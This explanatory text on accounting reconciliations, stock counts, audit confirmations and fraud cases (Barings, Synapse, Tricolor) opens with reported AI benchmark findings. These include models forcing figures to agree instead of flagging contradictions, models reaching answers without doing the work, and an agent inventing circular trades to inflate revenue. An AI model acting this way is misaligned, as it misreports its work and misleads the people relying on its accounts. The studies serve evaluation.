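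More recent tests mostly measure accuracy, so they don't show directly how often current models invent entries. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It gave six models bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write journal entries and a balance sheet, or report that the documents contradicted each other. The best, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, produced an exactly correct balance sheet in about 46% of the cases without contradictions.

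For some models, the researchers then had a program recalculate the balance sheet from the model's own entries, show the model where its reported figures differed and let it revise them once. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three models. But those models also became worse at identifying contradictory documents, by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

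The 13-point fall was not statistically significant, and this part of the test had only 23 contradictory cases. But Claude Haiku 4.5's 52-point fall means it missed about 12 more of them. Tumpati and colleagues attribute the losses to the feedback, which pushed models to make the figures agree when they should have reported a problem. The check compared two things the model had written and added no new information about the documents. A company using such a check would do well to look for contradictions by some other means before showing the model the gap.

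Stronger models also mistake agreement between records for proof that they are correct. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a law firm that pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's list of these costs with the corresponding account. Both came to zero, and the model reported that they reconciled. However, the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as its own expense, so the fees were missing from both. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees.

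That was one of ten public practice tasks. The main test has 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best on the reconciliations, meeting 59.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 93 of them no model was ever completely right. Mercor, which built the test with the finance software company Ramp, chose tasks that were difficult for three earlier models, so the scores probably understate how well models do routine work.

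*Finch* uses messier material, including spreadsheets and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Its 172 workflows cover finance and accounting generally, not just reconciliation. GPT 5.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, passed 38.4% of them, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper.

Models can also report errors where there are none. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) had models check whether published company accounts were consistent, using a list of relationships to examine. Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct accounts as wrong, which would leave a human reviewer with nearly all the work. One run flagged none of the correct accounts and found every inserted error when the figures were unrounded, but it found only 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded as they would be in practice.

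The results look better when accountants stay involved. A Stanford and MIT study described in Public Accountant found that accountants using AI bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no fall in quality. In that arrangement, the software can propose matches and entries, while a person responsible for the books decides whether to accept them.

The reviewer should ask where each figure came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) assessed 97 tasks and found that the Claude models Opus and Sonnet reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. Most of these cases involved a value that matched the expected answer but did not appear in anything the model had read or in its code's output. A plug entry has the same fault, so the reviewer can use the same test on both, checking that the amount traces back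 to a document or calculation that existed before anyone knew what answer was needed.

Tracing amounts would not be enough against agents that arrange real transactions only to make their results look better. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which six AI agents run a coffee supply chain, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to inflate revenue or net income when under pressure to meet targets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part when it was the trading partner. If two real companies made such trades, money would leave one account and come back, and both banks would record it accurately. Every payment would match an entry in the books, so the reconciliation would find nothing wrong.

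## Tie-outs between detailed records and the general ledger

A bank statement covers only cash. Nobody outside the company sends a complete monthly record of what customers owe, or of most other balances, so the accountant relies on a tie-out between the company's own subledger and control account.

### One month's receivables

Suppose the refrigerator wholesaler's customer pages added up to $212,000 at the end of March, the same as the control account. In April the wholesaler bills customers $96,000 and collects $90,000, so both records should end the month at $218,000. Instead the control account shows $219,700 and the pages add up to $215,850. The accountant splits the $3,850 difference by type of entry.

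| ($) | Control account | Customer pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, March 31 | 212,000 | 212,000 | 0 |
| April sales | +91,700 | +95,100 | −3,400 |
| April payments | −90,000 | −91,250 | +1,250 |
| Manual entry, April 30 | +6,000 | 0 | +6,000 |
| Balance, April 30 | 219,700 | 215,850 | +3,850 |

The payments line doesn't match because a clerk deducted one customer's $1,250 payment twice from that customer's page. A manager typed the $6,000 straight into the control account, so no customer's page includes it.

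The sales line takes longer to explain because it contains two errors, which the accountant finds by comparing sales day by day. The wholesaler's order system sends each day's invoices to the general ledger as one batch, and the $4,300 batch for April 17 never arrived. Separately, a $900 invoice reached the general ledger but not the restaurant's page.

If she had looked only at the closing balances, she would have searched for a $3,850 error that doesn't exist. The balances would have agreed, with all four errors still in the books, if the manager had typed in $2,150 instead of $6,000.

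She corrects each error in the record that contains it, and both records then show $218,000. A colleague in a hurry might instead cut the control account by $3,850 with a plug entry. The records would then agree on a figure $2,150 too low, and nobody would chase the restaurant for the $900 it owes.

### What a tie-out cannot find

The manager's $6,000 shows up as a difference because no customer's account includes it. If he had billed a false customer through the order system instead, the system would have copied the $6,000 to both records and they would have matched, as with the invented refrigerator sale.

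Better software makes this copying more reliable, which prevents most of the errors that a tie-out can find but does not remove the false customer. Five years of monthly agreement between the two records is good evidence that the wholesaler's systems pass data along correctly, but it doesn't show that the customers exist.

A tie-out also misses a payment posted to the wrong customer's page, as in lapping, because the total is still right.

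A tie-out does make the detailed list more useful for other tests. False customers don't pay, so an accountant who sorts unpaid invoices by age should notice the $6,000 after a few months, unless the manager keeps cancelling the invoice and issuing a new one. This test works only if the list is complete. If the list didn't have to add up to the control account, the manager could remove the page with the false invoice before handing it over.

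### Matching three documents before paying

When a company buys goods, different people usually write the records, so a stronger comparison is possible. In a *three-way match*, a clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's receiving report and the supplier's invoice before the company pays.

Suppose the wholesaler's buyer orders ten refrigerators at $600 each. The warehouse receives eight, but the supplier bills for ten at $620 each, or $6,200. The order shows that the price is wrong, and the receiving report shows that two refrigerators are missing. The clerk approves $4,800 and asks the supplier about the other $1,400.

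The supplier cannot collect the extra money alone, because it writes only the invoice. It would need someone in the warehouse to report receiving two refrigerators that never came, and the buyer to put the higher price on the order. The match also happens before payment, so it prevents some losses that a bank reconciliation could only detect.

How independent the matched records are depends on how people do their jobs. If the warehouse worker copies the quantity from the order without counting, the receiving report only repeats the order's quantity. For this reason, some companies leave the quantity off the warehouse's copy of the order.

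Collusion removes the remaining protection. A buyer who takes bribes can order refrigerators at $700 when other suppliers charge $600, and all three documents will agree on $700. To bill for goods that never arrive, the buyer and the supplier also need the warehouse worker's cooperation. If the buyer secretly owns the supplier, the invoice no longer comes from an outsider, and the worker's signature is the only remaining check.

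Services are harder to check than goods because no warehouse receives them. The manager who hired a consultant or repair firm often also signs that the work took place, so the false repair bill in the bank reconciliation would be easy to get through.

### Barings: one man on both sides

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, the head of its futures subsidiary in Singapore, lost £827 million on unauthorised trades. The Board of Banking Supervision published the report of its official inquiry that July, and the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, summarised it for Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

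A futures contract commits a trader to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The exchange requires a deposit, called *margin*, and asks for more as the position loses money. Barings in London sent the margin money to Singapore. The total sent should have tied out to the sum of the margin on each client's position and on the bank's own.

The inquiry found that London sent the money without any independent check on the requests or any attempt to reconcile them to a known trading position. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why these loans apparently exceeded £300 million when clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

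*How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995), which draws on a confidential report for the bank's administrators, describes how London had much of the information it needed for the comparison. Singapore sent client data every day, which the London settlements office used to calculate how much margin clients needed. Leeson's office in Singapore asked for more than that, in round amounts. London staff seem to have assumed that the excess covered positions held by Baring Securities Japan, but that company got its funding elsewhere. The unreconciled amount was £22 million at the end of 1993, £120 million a year later and £306 million on February 24, 1995.

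Leeson could hide the cause because he also ran the *back office*, which records and settles trades. He put his unauthorised trades in an account numbered 88888. According to the case study *Not Just One Man*, he had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London. He also had staff change the prices of trades between 88888 and the authorised accounts, so that the authorised accounts showed profits and 88888 took the losses. Gleeson reports that at month ends Leeson apparently moved most of the account's balance to fictitious debtors, then reversed the entries a day or more later.

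In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the exchange and bank reconciliations, but he kept all these duties. Around the end of the year, the group treasurer pointed out that nobody had yet reconciled the client loans. Managers gave the job to the regional operations director and Leeson.

Records that Leeson did not control could have exposed him. The Osaka exchange published his positions there every week, and his cover story required him to hold opposite positions in Singapore. According to The Independent, the Singapore exchange complained on January 11, 1995, that it could not get an adequate explanation of a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888. The account also still appeared in a margin file sent to London, but Clarke told Parliament that nobody in London had analysed the information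 about it.

These warnings were harder to recognise at the time. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points out that Leeson's authorised business involved very large positions across two exchanges and four subsidiaries, so large requests for money did not look strange. The hidden loss was just over £200 million at the end of 1994, against recorded group capital of about £350 million, and the bank might have survived if it had found the loss then. The loss roughly quadrupled in the next two months.

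### Synapse: the list and the money in different companies

Synapse Financial Technologies was an American company that connected savings apps such as Yotta and Juno with banks. Customers paid in through an app, and the money went into a *for-benefit-of account*, a pooled account for many customers at one of Synapse's partner banks. Synapse kept the list of how much belonged to each customer, so the list and the money were in different organisations, whereas Barings had both the requests and the client data inside one group.

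A tie-out here compares Synapse's list of customer balances with the bank's balance. The bank keeps its own balance, so it is a better record to compare against than a company's own control account. Suppose the list shows three customers with $500, $300 and $200, and the bank holds $800. The comparison shows that $200 is missing, but only Synapse could identify whose it is, because the bank has no customer names.

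Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Jelena McWilliams, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), became trustee on May 24. In her June 13 court report (Cravath, 2024), she described partner banks that had lost access to Synapse's systems, had reason to think its ledger was inaccurate, and had found unexpected shortfalls in their pooled accounts. The banks had no established way to share data with each other.

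McWilliams estimated that the banks held roughly $180 million of the $265 million that customers should have had, a gap of $85 million, Banking Dive reported. Her June 13 report put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million, a range that came from at least one partner bank. She later reported that the banks had held about $219 million in May 2024, but the estimated shortfall stayed at $65 million to $95 million. If no bank held a surplus, the later figures imply that customers should have had at least $284 million, so the amount owed to them was also uncertain.

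Money may also have moved between banks without Synapse's list being updated. If the list placed a customer's $500 at Evolve Bank & Trust while the money was at Lineage Bank, Evolve would find a shortfall and Lineage a surplus. Resolving this requires a single reconciliation across all the banks. In November 2024 McWilliams wrote that the bankrupt company had no money for an independent reconciliation and no staff to help with one, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*.

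Instead, each bank reconciled its own accounts. By December the banks had returned more than $191 million, or 87% of what they had reported holding. McWilliams attached some of the banks' explanations to her report but did not endorse them.

Results varied widely around the average. In The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse's collapse* (2025), Bradley Lott-Tillery said that he had deposited about $30,100 through Yotta and that Evolve said it held $0.69 of it. Deposit insurance did not help him, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had.

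McWilliams concluded that a shortfall existed before the bankruptcy but that she lacked the resources to find its cause or exact size. She asked the court to dismiss the case or move it to Chapter 7, the procedure for liquidating a company, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. The National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026) blames the collapse on record-keeping, since Synapse could not reliably match customers to their shares of the pooled accounts. That explains why the banks struggled to tell whose money was missing, but it doesn't explain where the money went. PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reported that Lineage agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement, with the FDIC in July 2026.

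### Rules for whoever holds the list

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), for pooled accounts that customers use to make payments. American Banker reported that banks would have to keep records of who owns the money and each owner's balance. If a middleman collapsed, the bank would still know whom to pay.

The rule would have the bank hold the list, but the names and balances would often still come from the middleman or the app. Any errors in their records would carry over to the bank's copy, so the bank would also need to compare the list with the money it holds. In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew several other proposals but did not withdraw this one or say how it would proceed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025).

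Britain has gone further. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms there, announced stricter rules for payment and electronic money firms in *PS25/12*, effective May 7, 2026. *CASS 15.8 Records, accounts and reconciliations* requires each firm to carry out each of two reconciliations at least once every reconciliation day, not counting weekends and bank holidays.

The *internal* reconciliation compares what the firm should be holding for its customers with what its own books show it holds. The firm must use its own records for this, not its bank statements. The *external* reconciliation then compares those books with the banks' records. If the firm should be holding £1,000 for customers but the bank has only £800, the external reconciliation finds the gap when the books show £1,000, and the internal one finds it when the books show £800.

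The FCA also makes firms ignore negative balances when they calculate how much money to hold for customers, because a matching total can hide a shortfall. Suppose two customers have £500 and £700 in their accounts and a third is overdrawn by £200. The balances add up to £1,000, so a pool of £1,000 appears to match. But the firm owes the first two customers £1,200, and they shouldn't have to cover the third one's debt.

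When the internal check finds a shortfall, the firm must normally cover it by the end of the same day. If the firm cannot immediately explain an external difference, it must assume that the record requiring more money is correct and add its own funds until it settles the matter. A firm that cannot reconcile must tell the FCA in writing without delay. Under these rules, a firm with an unexplained gap like Barings's £306 million would have had to put in its own money from the day the gap appeared.

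The firm still does the checking itself, although the regime also requires an outside audit. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that firms are exempt if they haven't had to protect more than £100,000 at any time in the previous 53 weeks. Both reconciliations depend on the firm's list of customers. If a deposit reached the bank but not the list, the bank would hold more than the firm expected, and an honest investigation should find the customer. If an employee pocketed a cash deposit without recording it, neither reconciliation would reveal the theft, and only the customer could show that the firm had taken the money.

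## Physical counts of stock

The tie-out missed the false customer because the order system had written both records. A physical count compares the books with the goods, which a bookkeeper cannot change by editing an entry. If a storekeeper records ten refrigerators that never arrived, the count will find ten fewer than the books show.

The figure to compare with the count comes from an identity:

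expected stock = opening stock + receipts − issues

Issues are goods that left the store for any reason. Suppose the wholesaler started April with 120 refrigerators, received 80 and issued 95. The books show 105 on April 30, but the counters find 99.

The accountant looks into the six missing refrigerators. A truck left with three of them that afternoon, and the bookkeeper didn't enter the shipment until May 1, so the books should have said 102. Another was in the returns area, which the counters had skipped, so the count should have been 100. She cannot explain the last two. Someone may have stolen them, or the warehouse may have recorded a delivery of eight as ten.

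The identity is only useful if someone other than the storekeeper controls the records of receipts and issues. If he had stolen the two refrigerators and recorded them as scrapped, the expected figure would have fallen to 100 and matched the count. To catch this, the accountant would need to check the scrapping entry against something the storekeeper didn't write, such as a scrap dealer's receipt.

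Some small businesses don't record stock as it leaves. They count the stock at the end of the period and assume they sold everything that is gone. In this example, the owner would calculate that she sold 120 + 80 − 100 = 100 refrigerators. That figure includes the two missing ones, so no difference would appear. She could still find the gap by comparing the 100 with the 98 refrigerators on her sales invoices.

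### How to run a count

GAO's *Best Practices in Achieving Consistent, Accurate Physical Counts of Inventory* (2002) describes how seven large companies, including Boeing and FedEx, counted stock at 12 sites. Four sites shut down the warehouse to count everything at once, because counters can miss a moving item or count it twice. The other eight counted part of their stock each day, week or month, and mostly kept working. One put a hold on the items due for counting that day so staff would normally leave them alone.

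Ten of the 12 sites used *blind* counts, in which the counters knew which item to count but not how many the books showed. A counter who knows that the books show 20 may glance at the shelf and write 20. The other two sites used specialist counters with no other warehouse duties and showed them the quantity, because these counters could often resolve a difference on the spot.

A second team can then recount the stock without seeing the first team's figures. To save time, companies often recount only the items that differ from the books. At one site, a different counter had to recount these items within eight hours. If an item's gap was still above $400, staff counted it everywhere in the warehouse. But nobody recounts an item if the first counter wrote down the expected number without counting, which is another reason to keep that number from the counters.

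As with sales and shipments, the checker tests in both directions, from the stock sheet to the shelf and from the shelf to the sheet. GAO found that at least nine of the 12 sites traced goods from the shelf back to the records in addition to their regular counts. Numbered tags help show whether every item was counted. Counters leave half of each tag on the item and return the other half, so a supervisor can walk round looking for items without tags.

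The accountant then checks the *cut-off*, which is whether the books and the count stop at the same moment. They note the last delivery and the last shipment before the count and make sure the books include everything up to those two and nothing after. The three refrigerators on the truck were an innocent cut-off error. A manager who wants higher profits might record a sale on April 30 but leave the refrigerator in the warehouse to be counted, so that the company reports both the revenue and the stock.

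Finally, someone has to investigate the differences before changing the books. Replacing 105 with 99 would make the records agree, but the company would learn nothing about the two missing refrigerators. Three of the sites that counted in stages investigated every difference. Others ignored small ones, up to 5% of the quantity for some products, which could let someone steal a little at a time without being noticed. Listing shortages and surpluses separately also helps, because it keeps them from canceling out.

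### Counting a sample

An auditor can rarely count everything. Suppose a fraction *p* of the stock records is wrong and she picks items at random from a large warehouse. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a correct record, so the probability that all *n* picks do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one bad record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the records are wrong, counting 59 randomly chosen items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number needed rises quickly as errors become rarer.

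| Share of records that are wrong | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen items and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong. But a serious theft can affect far fewer records than that. If a thief has taken all the stock of five expensive parts from a warehouse with 10,000 kinds of item, a random sample of 59 has about a 3% chance of including any of the five.

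The remedy is to check high-value stock more closely. One manufacturer in GAO's guide ranked items by value and turnover, then counted the top 10% four times a year and the bottom 40% once. An auditor can also randomly sample dollars of recorded value instead of items. If the five kinds of part account for 10% of the recorded value of the stock, a sample of 59 dollars has a 99.8% chance of including at least one from those parts. But this method finds only goods that the books overstate. An item recorded at zero has no dollars to sample, so the auditor still needs to pick items from the shelf and check them against the sheet.

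### Ordinary errors

A wrong record is also weaker evidence of theft than it may seem. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. At that rate, checking three records at random gives about a 96% chance of finding a wrong one, whether or not anyone is stealing. This was one company, but *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores* cites similar inaccuracy in other kinds of retail.

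Much of the inaccuracy in stock records has ordinary causes. A cashier scans one flavour of yoghurt twice instead of two flavours once each, a customer leaves a jar on the wrong shelf, or an employee throws away spoiled fruit without recording it. DeHoratius and Raman found that 26.4% of the variation in inaccuracy lay between product categories and only 2.7% between stores. A store with many wrong records may therefore just sell more of the products whose records are prone to error, so a manager should compare stores within the same product categories.

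Errors in stock records cost money even when nobody steals. Kang and Gershwin describe stores whose computers reorder goods according to the stock record. If the record shows five jars when the shelf is empty, the computer may not order more.

When a cashier scans one flavour as another, the count ends up too high for one and too low for the other, so these mistakes tend to cancel out. Theft by staff only reduces stock, and a persistent shortage in one category is therefore more suspicious than a large number of errors. Spoilage and shoplifting also reduce stock, so it helps to compare the shortage with the usual loss for those goods.

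### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a formal way to decide when a difference between a plant's records and its measured stock of plutonium is too large to ignore. The plant has to weigh and sample the plutonium rather than count it, and every measurement has some error. The inspectors need to know whether a difference could mean that someone has diverted plutonium to a weapon.

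Nuclear plants call the difference between recorded and measured stock *material unaccounted for*. The Department of Energy, which runs US nuclear weapons programmes, gives the formula as opening stock plus increases, minus decreases, minus the closing stock that the plant measures. The result should be zero for items that can be counted, such as sealed fuel rods, but a nonzero difference is normal for loose material.

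Suppose a plant opens with 300 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and measures 317 kg at the end. The books show 320 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 1 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 kg.

The inspectors then choose a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold of 3.3 kg, or 1.65 standard errors, measurement error alone will cause an alarm 5% of the time. The 3 kg difference is just below this, so it raises no alarm. If 8 kg were missing, the measured difference would be centred on 8 kg and would exceed the threshold about 99% of the time. If 4 kg were missing, it would exceed the threshold about 64% of the time.

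The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A loss of that size is harder to detect in a larger plant because measurement error grows with the size of the plant. The last column below assumes a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, so the alarm is set at 132 kg.

| True loss | Chance of an alarm, standard error 2 kg | Chance of an alarm, standard error 80 kg |
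|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 4 kg | 64% | 5.5% |
| 8 kg | 99% | 6% |

At the larger plant, the test can barely distinguish the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb from no theft at all. Marvin Miller of MIT concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

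Checking every month instead of every year helps somewhat. If the standard error shrinks in proportion to the interval, to about 6.7 kg, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss in one month is about 33%. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief who spreads the 8 kg over the year takes only about 0.7 kg a month, so inspectors also need to track the running total.

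The same arithmetic applies to a shop. If honest differences in its stock have a standard error of $2,000 around the usual loss, and the owner investigates any loss more than $3,300 above it, she will notice a $4,000 theft about 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more thefts but also make her investigate more innocent mistakes.

The plant's operator supplies all four figures, so none of this helps if the operator falsifies them. Inspectors therefore also measure some of the material themselves.

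### McKesson and Robbins

American auditors did not have to watch companies count their stock until after a scandal at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, in 1938. Its president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and his brothers, some of whom also worked there under false names, had invented a large trade in crude drugs supposedly stored in Canada. The company reported about $87 million of assets, including about $10 million of stock and $9 million of customer debts that did not exist.

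The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the books with purchase orders, invoices and shipping papers, much as in a three-way match. The records agreed because the brothers had forged all three kinds of document. The auditors did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, and normal practice at the time did not require either. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, exposed the fraud after he grew suspicious of the drug business and found that credit reports about its supposed agent were forged.

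In 1939 the accounting profession made it normal procedure for auditors to observe stock counts and to confirm debts with customers. The PCAOB's *AS 2510* retains the duty to observe stock counts, and an auditor who gives an opinion without doing so must be able to justify that opinion.

The company counts its own stock. Under an older PCAOB text, the auditor attends the count, tests it and makes inquiries to judge how far to rely on what the company says about its stock. An auditor who makes her own test counts should keep a copy of them, because the company could change the count sheets after she leaves. The PCAOB has been considering revising these rules, which are among its oldest.

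### The salad oil fraud

A count can be wrong even when the counter sees the goods. In the early 1960s, Anthony De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, a New Jersey company that borrowed money against soybean oil in its storage tanks. A subsidiary of American Express looked after the tanks and issued warehouse receipts stating how much oil the tanks held. Lenders accepted the receipts as security.

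Many of the tanks contained mostly water. Oil floats, so an inspector who took a sample from the top found oil, and a depth measurement showed a full tank. Pipes between the tanks also let workers move the same oil from one to another ahead of the inspectors. When Allied collapsed in November 1963, the lenders and American Express together lost more than $150 million, and De Angelis went to prison.

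Ordinary count procedures could have prevented much of this. Samples from several depths would have found the water, and stopping all movement and measuring every tank at once would have kept workers from showing the same oil twice. The warehouse company was also less independent than it looked, because it had hired custodians from Allied's own staff. Even without access to the tanks, lenders could have compared Allied's claimed holdings with US government statistics. Later accounts point out that Allied claimed to hold more vegetable oil than those statistics showed for the whole country.

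### Assets pledged to several lenders

A company can also cheat lenders with goods that exist. Businesses often borrow against *collateral*, assets that a lender can take if the borrower doesn't repay. Suppose a car dealer has ten cars worth $20,000 each and pledges cars 1 to 6 to one bank and cars 5 to 10 to another. Each bank sends someone to count its six cars, and all six are there. The banks believe they have $240,000 of collateral between them, but the ten cars are worth $200,000. Someone would have to compare the two lists to discover that cars 5 and 6 are on both.

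A count tests whether goods exist. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, treats ownership as a separate question in its guidance on auditing stock. Neither bank's counter could have told who owned the cars by looking at them.

Prosecutors say this happened on a large scale at Tricolor, a US company that sold used cars on credit and borrowed against its customers' loans. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. According to the Justice Department's *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral by August 2025 but had only about $1.4 billion. The indictment alleges that executives pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered the data on nearly worthless loans so that they seemed to qualify as collateral. Comparing lenders' lists would reveal the double pledging,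 but detecting the altered data would require a record of whether customers were still paying.

The indictment also quotes a secretly recorded call in which Daniel Chu, Tricolor's founder, allegedly said it "would be a problem" if a lender sent an auditor and asked to see the data on screen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has since sued three former executives over bonds backed by the loans, on which investors are owed about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*).

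Three former executives have pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). Their pleas make it hard to doubt that there was a fraud, but Chu pleaded not guilty and his role remains in dispute. The judge set a hearing for October 7, 2026, on whether agents had seized his electronic records illegally. The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) reported a trial date of October 19, with February 1, 2027, as a backup date.

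First Brands, a maker of car parts, went bankrupt the same month as Tricolor. The Justice Department's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026) alleges that its founder, Patrick James, had First Brands sell stock to companies he owned, which borrowed against it. The same stock was already collateral for First Brands' main lenders and stayed on its balance sheet. Fortune (2025) reported that Charles Moore, who was running the company in bankruptcy, also found that the supposedly transferred stock still appeared to count towards First Brands' other loans.

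A former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, told a judge that he had pledged collateral twice, inflated invoices and falsified financial statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). James and his brother Edward, who also faces charges, pleaded not guilty. The charges against them were still allegations in September 2026, when a judge converted the remaining bankruptcy cases to liquidation, according to the National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* (2026).

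In that account, several of First Brands' lending programmes relied on the same reports, which the company had prepared. Nobody could later match the reports to invoices, stock or payments. The court appointed an independent examiner with a $7 million budget, but the money ran short before the examiner could determine who owned what, and the court refused a request for more.

The National Law Review recommends that lenders have outsiders count the stock and insist on a unique identifier for each asset across all of a borrower's loans. A count would expose invented stock, but lenders also need the identifiers to catch a car that two banks have each counted. The identifiers help only if the lenders compare their lists or use a shared register, and the comparison may miss a lender whose loans are kept off the borrower's balance sheet, as some of First Brands' loans allegedly were.

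## Confirmations from third parties

An auditor can check a debt by writing to the customer and asking it to confirm what it owes. If the wholesaler's manager bills a false customer $6,000 through the order system, a tie-out won't reveal it, and the auditor can't look for the $6,000 in the warehouse because a debt has no physical form.

A confirmation is useful only if the answer comes from the customer. Each step of the procedure blocks one way the manager could supply the answer himself.

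### How a confirmation works

The auditor first checks that the full customer list adds up to the control account, then picks customers from it to ask. If the manager chose them, he would leave out the false customer.

Next she checks each customer's address in a source the manager can't edit, such as a public register of companies. The wholesaler's customer file is easier to use, but he could have entered a post office box that he rents as the false customer's address. If she suspects that a customer's buyer has a secret deal with the wholesaler's salesperson, she can send the request to the customer's finance director instead of the buyer.

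She then posts the requests herself. If she left them in the wholesaler's mail tray, the manager could remove the one for the false customer and forge the reply. Replies go straight to her office for the same reason. The PCAOB lists signs that someone may have intercepted a request, such as a reply that comes from a different address, lacks a signature, or doesn't include a copy of the original request.

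Sometimes a customer sends the reply to the wholesaler by mistake. The auditor must then ask the customer to send it again, directly to her, because the wholesaler's manager could have changed the first one. A phone call doesn't count as a reply either. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023), which explains the PCAOB's reasons for its current rules, even a recorded video call doesn't count, although the auditor may use it as supporting evidence.

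If a customer doesn't answer, the auditor sends a second request. If that fails, she looks for other evidence of the debt, such as a shipping document or a later payment for the invoiced amount. She shouldn't write to a different customer instead. A customer who doesn't exist can't reply, so if she replaced everyone who didn't answer, she might miss a fake customer and conclude that all the debts were genuine.

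Finally, she investigates any *exception*, a reply that disagrees with the books. Suppose the books show that the restaurant owes $900 and the restaurant replies that it owes nothing. Its payment may be in the post, or a clerk may have stolen it. The auditor has to decide whether the books are wrong. Under the PCAOB's standard, she would generally do this by looking at evidence from outside the company, such as the bank's record of the payment.

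### Positive, blank and negative requests

A *positive* request asks the customer to reply whether or not it agrees with the balance. Most positive requests state the balance, for example "Our records show that you owe $900. Is this correct?" A signed reply is evidence that the customer exists and accepts the debt, but the customer may have signed without checking.

A *blank* request is a positive request that leaves out the balance and asks the customer to fill it in. A customer who writes "$900" without being shown the figure has almost certainly looked it up. The method works like a blind stock count and has a similar drawback, because it takes more effort and fewer people respond.

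A *negative* request asks the customer to reply only if it disagrees. An objection is useful evidence, but silence could mean that the customer agrees, threw the letter away, or doesn't exist. Negative requests are cheap to send in large numbers, and auditors have mostly used them for accounts such as bank deposits.

All three are better at finding false debts than missing ones if the auditor picks recipients from the list of recorded debts. To look for debts the wholesaler left out, she can write to regular suppliers whose recorded balance is zero and ask the wholesaler's banks about loans and guarantees, but she can't ask a lender she has never heard of.

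A truthful reply may also leave out something important. Suppose a dealer confirms that it owes a wholesaler $45,000 for 50 refrigerators, but the wholesaler's salesperson has promised in a private letter that the dealer can return any it doesn't sell. The amount is correct, but the wholesaler may have recorded the revenue too early. When a transaction is complex or unusual and carries a significant risk, the auditor should consider asking about its terms as well as its amount.

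### How often recipients notice an error

Researchers have tested confirmations by sending people deliberately wrong balances. Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, did this with customers of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, whose accounts averaged $73. He raised or lowered some balances by 5% or 20%, and a local accounting firm let him use its name so the requests looked like part of an audit.

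| Request | Customers | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, balance correct | 70 | 57 | 0 | 13 |
| Blank | 70 | 38 | 8 | 24 |
| Positive, balance too high | 68 | 33 | 18 | 17 |
| Positive, balance too low | 68 | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Negative, balance too high | 68 | 13 | 0 | 55 |
| Negative, balance too low | 68 | 13 | 1 | 54 |

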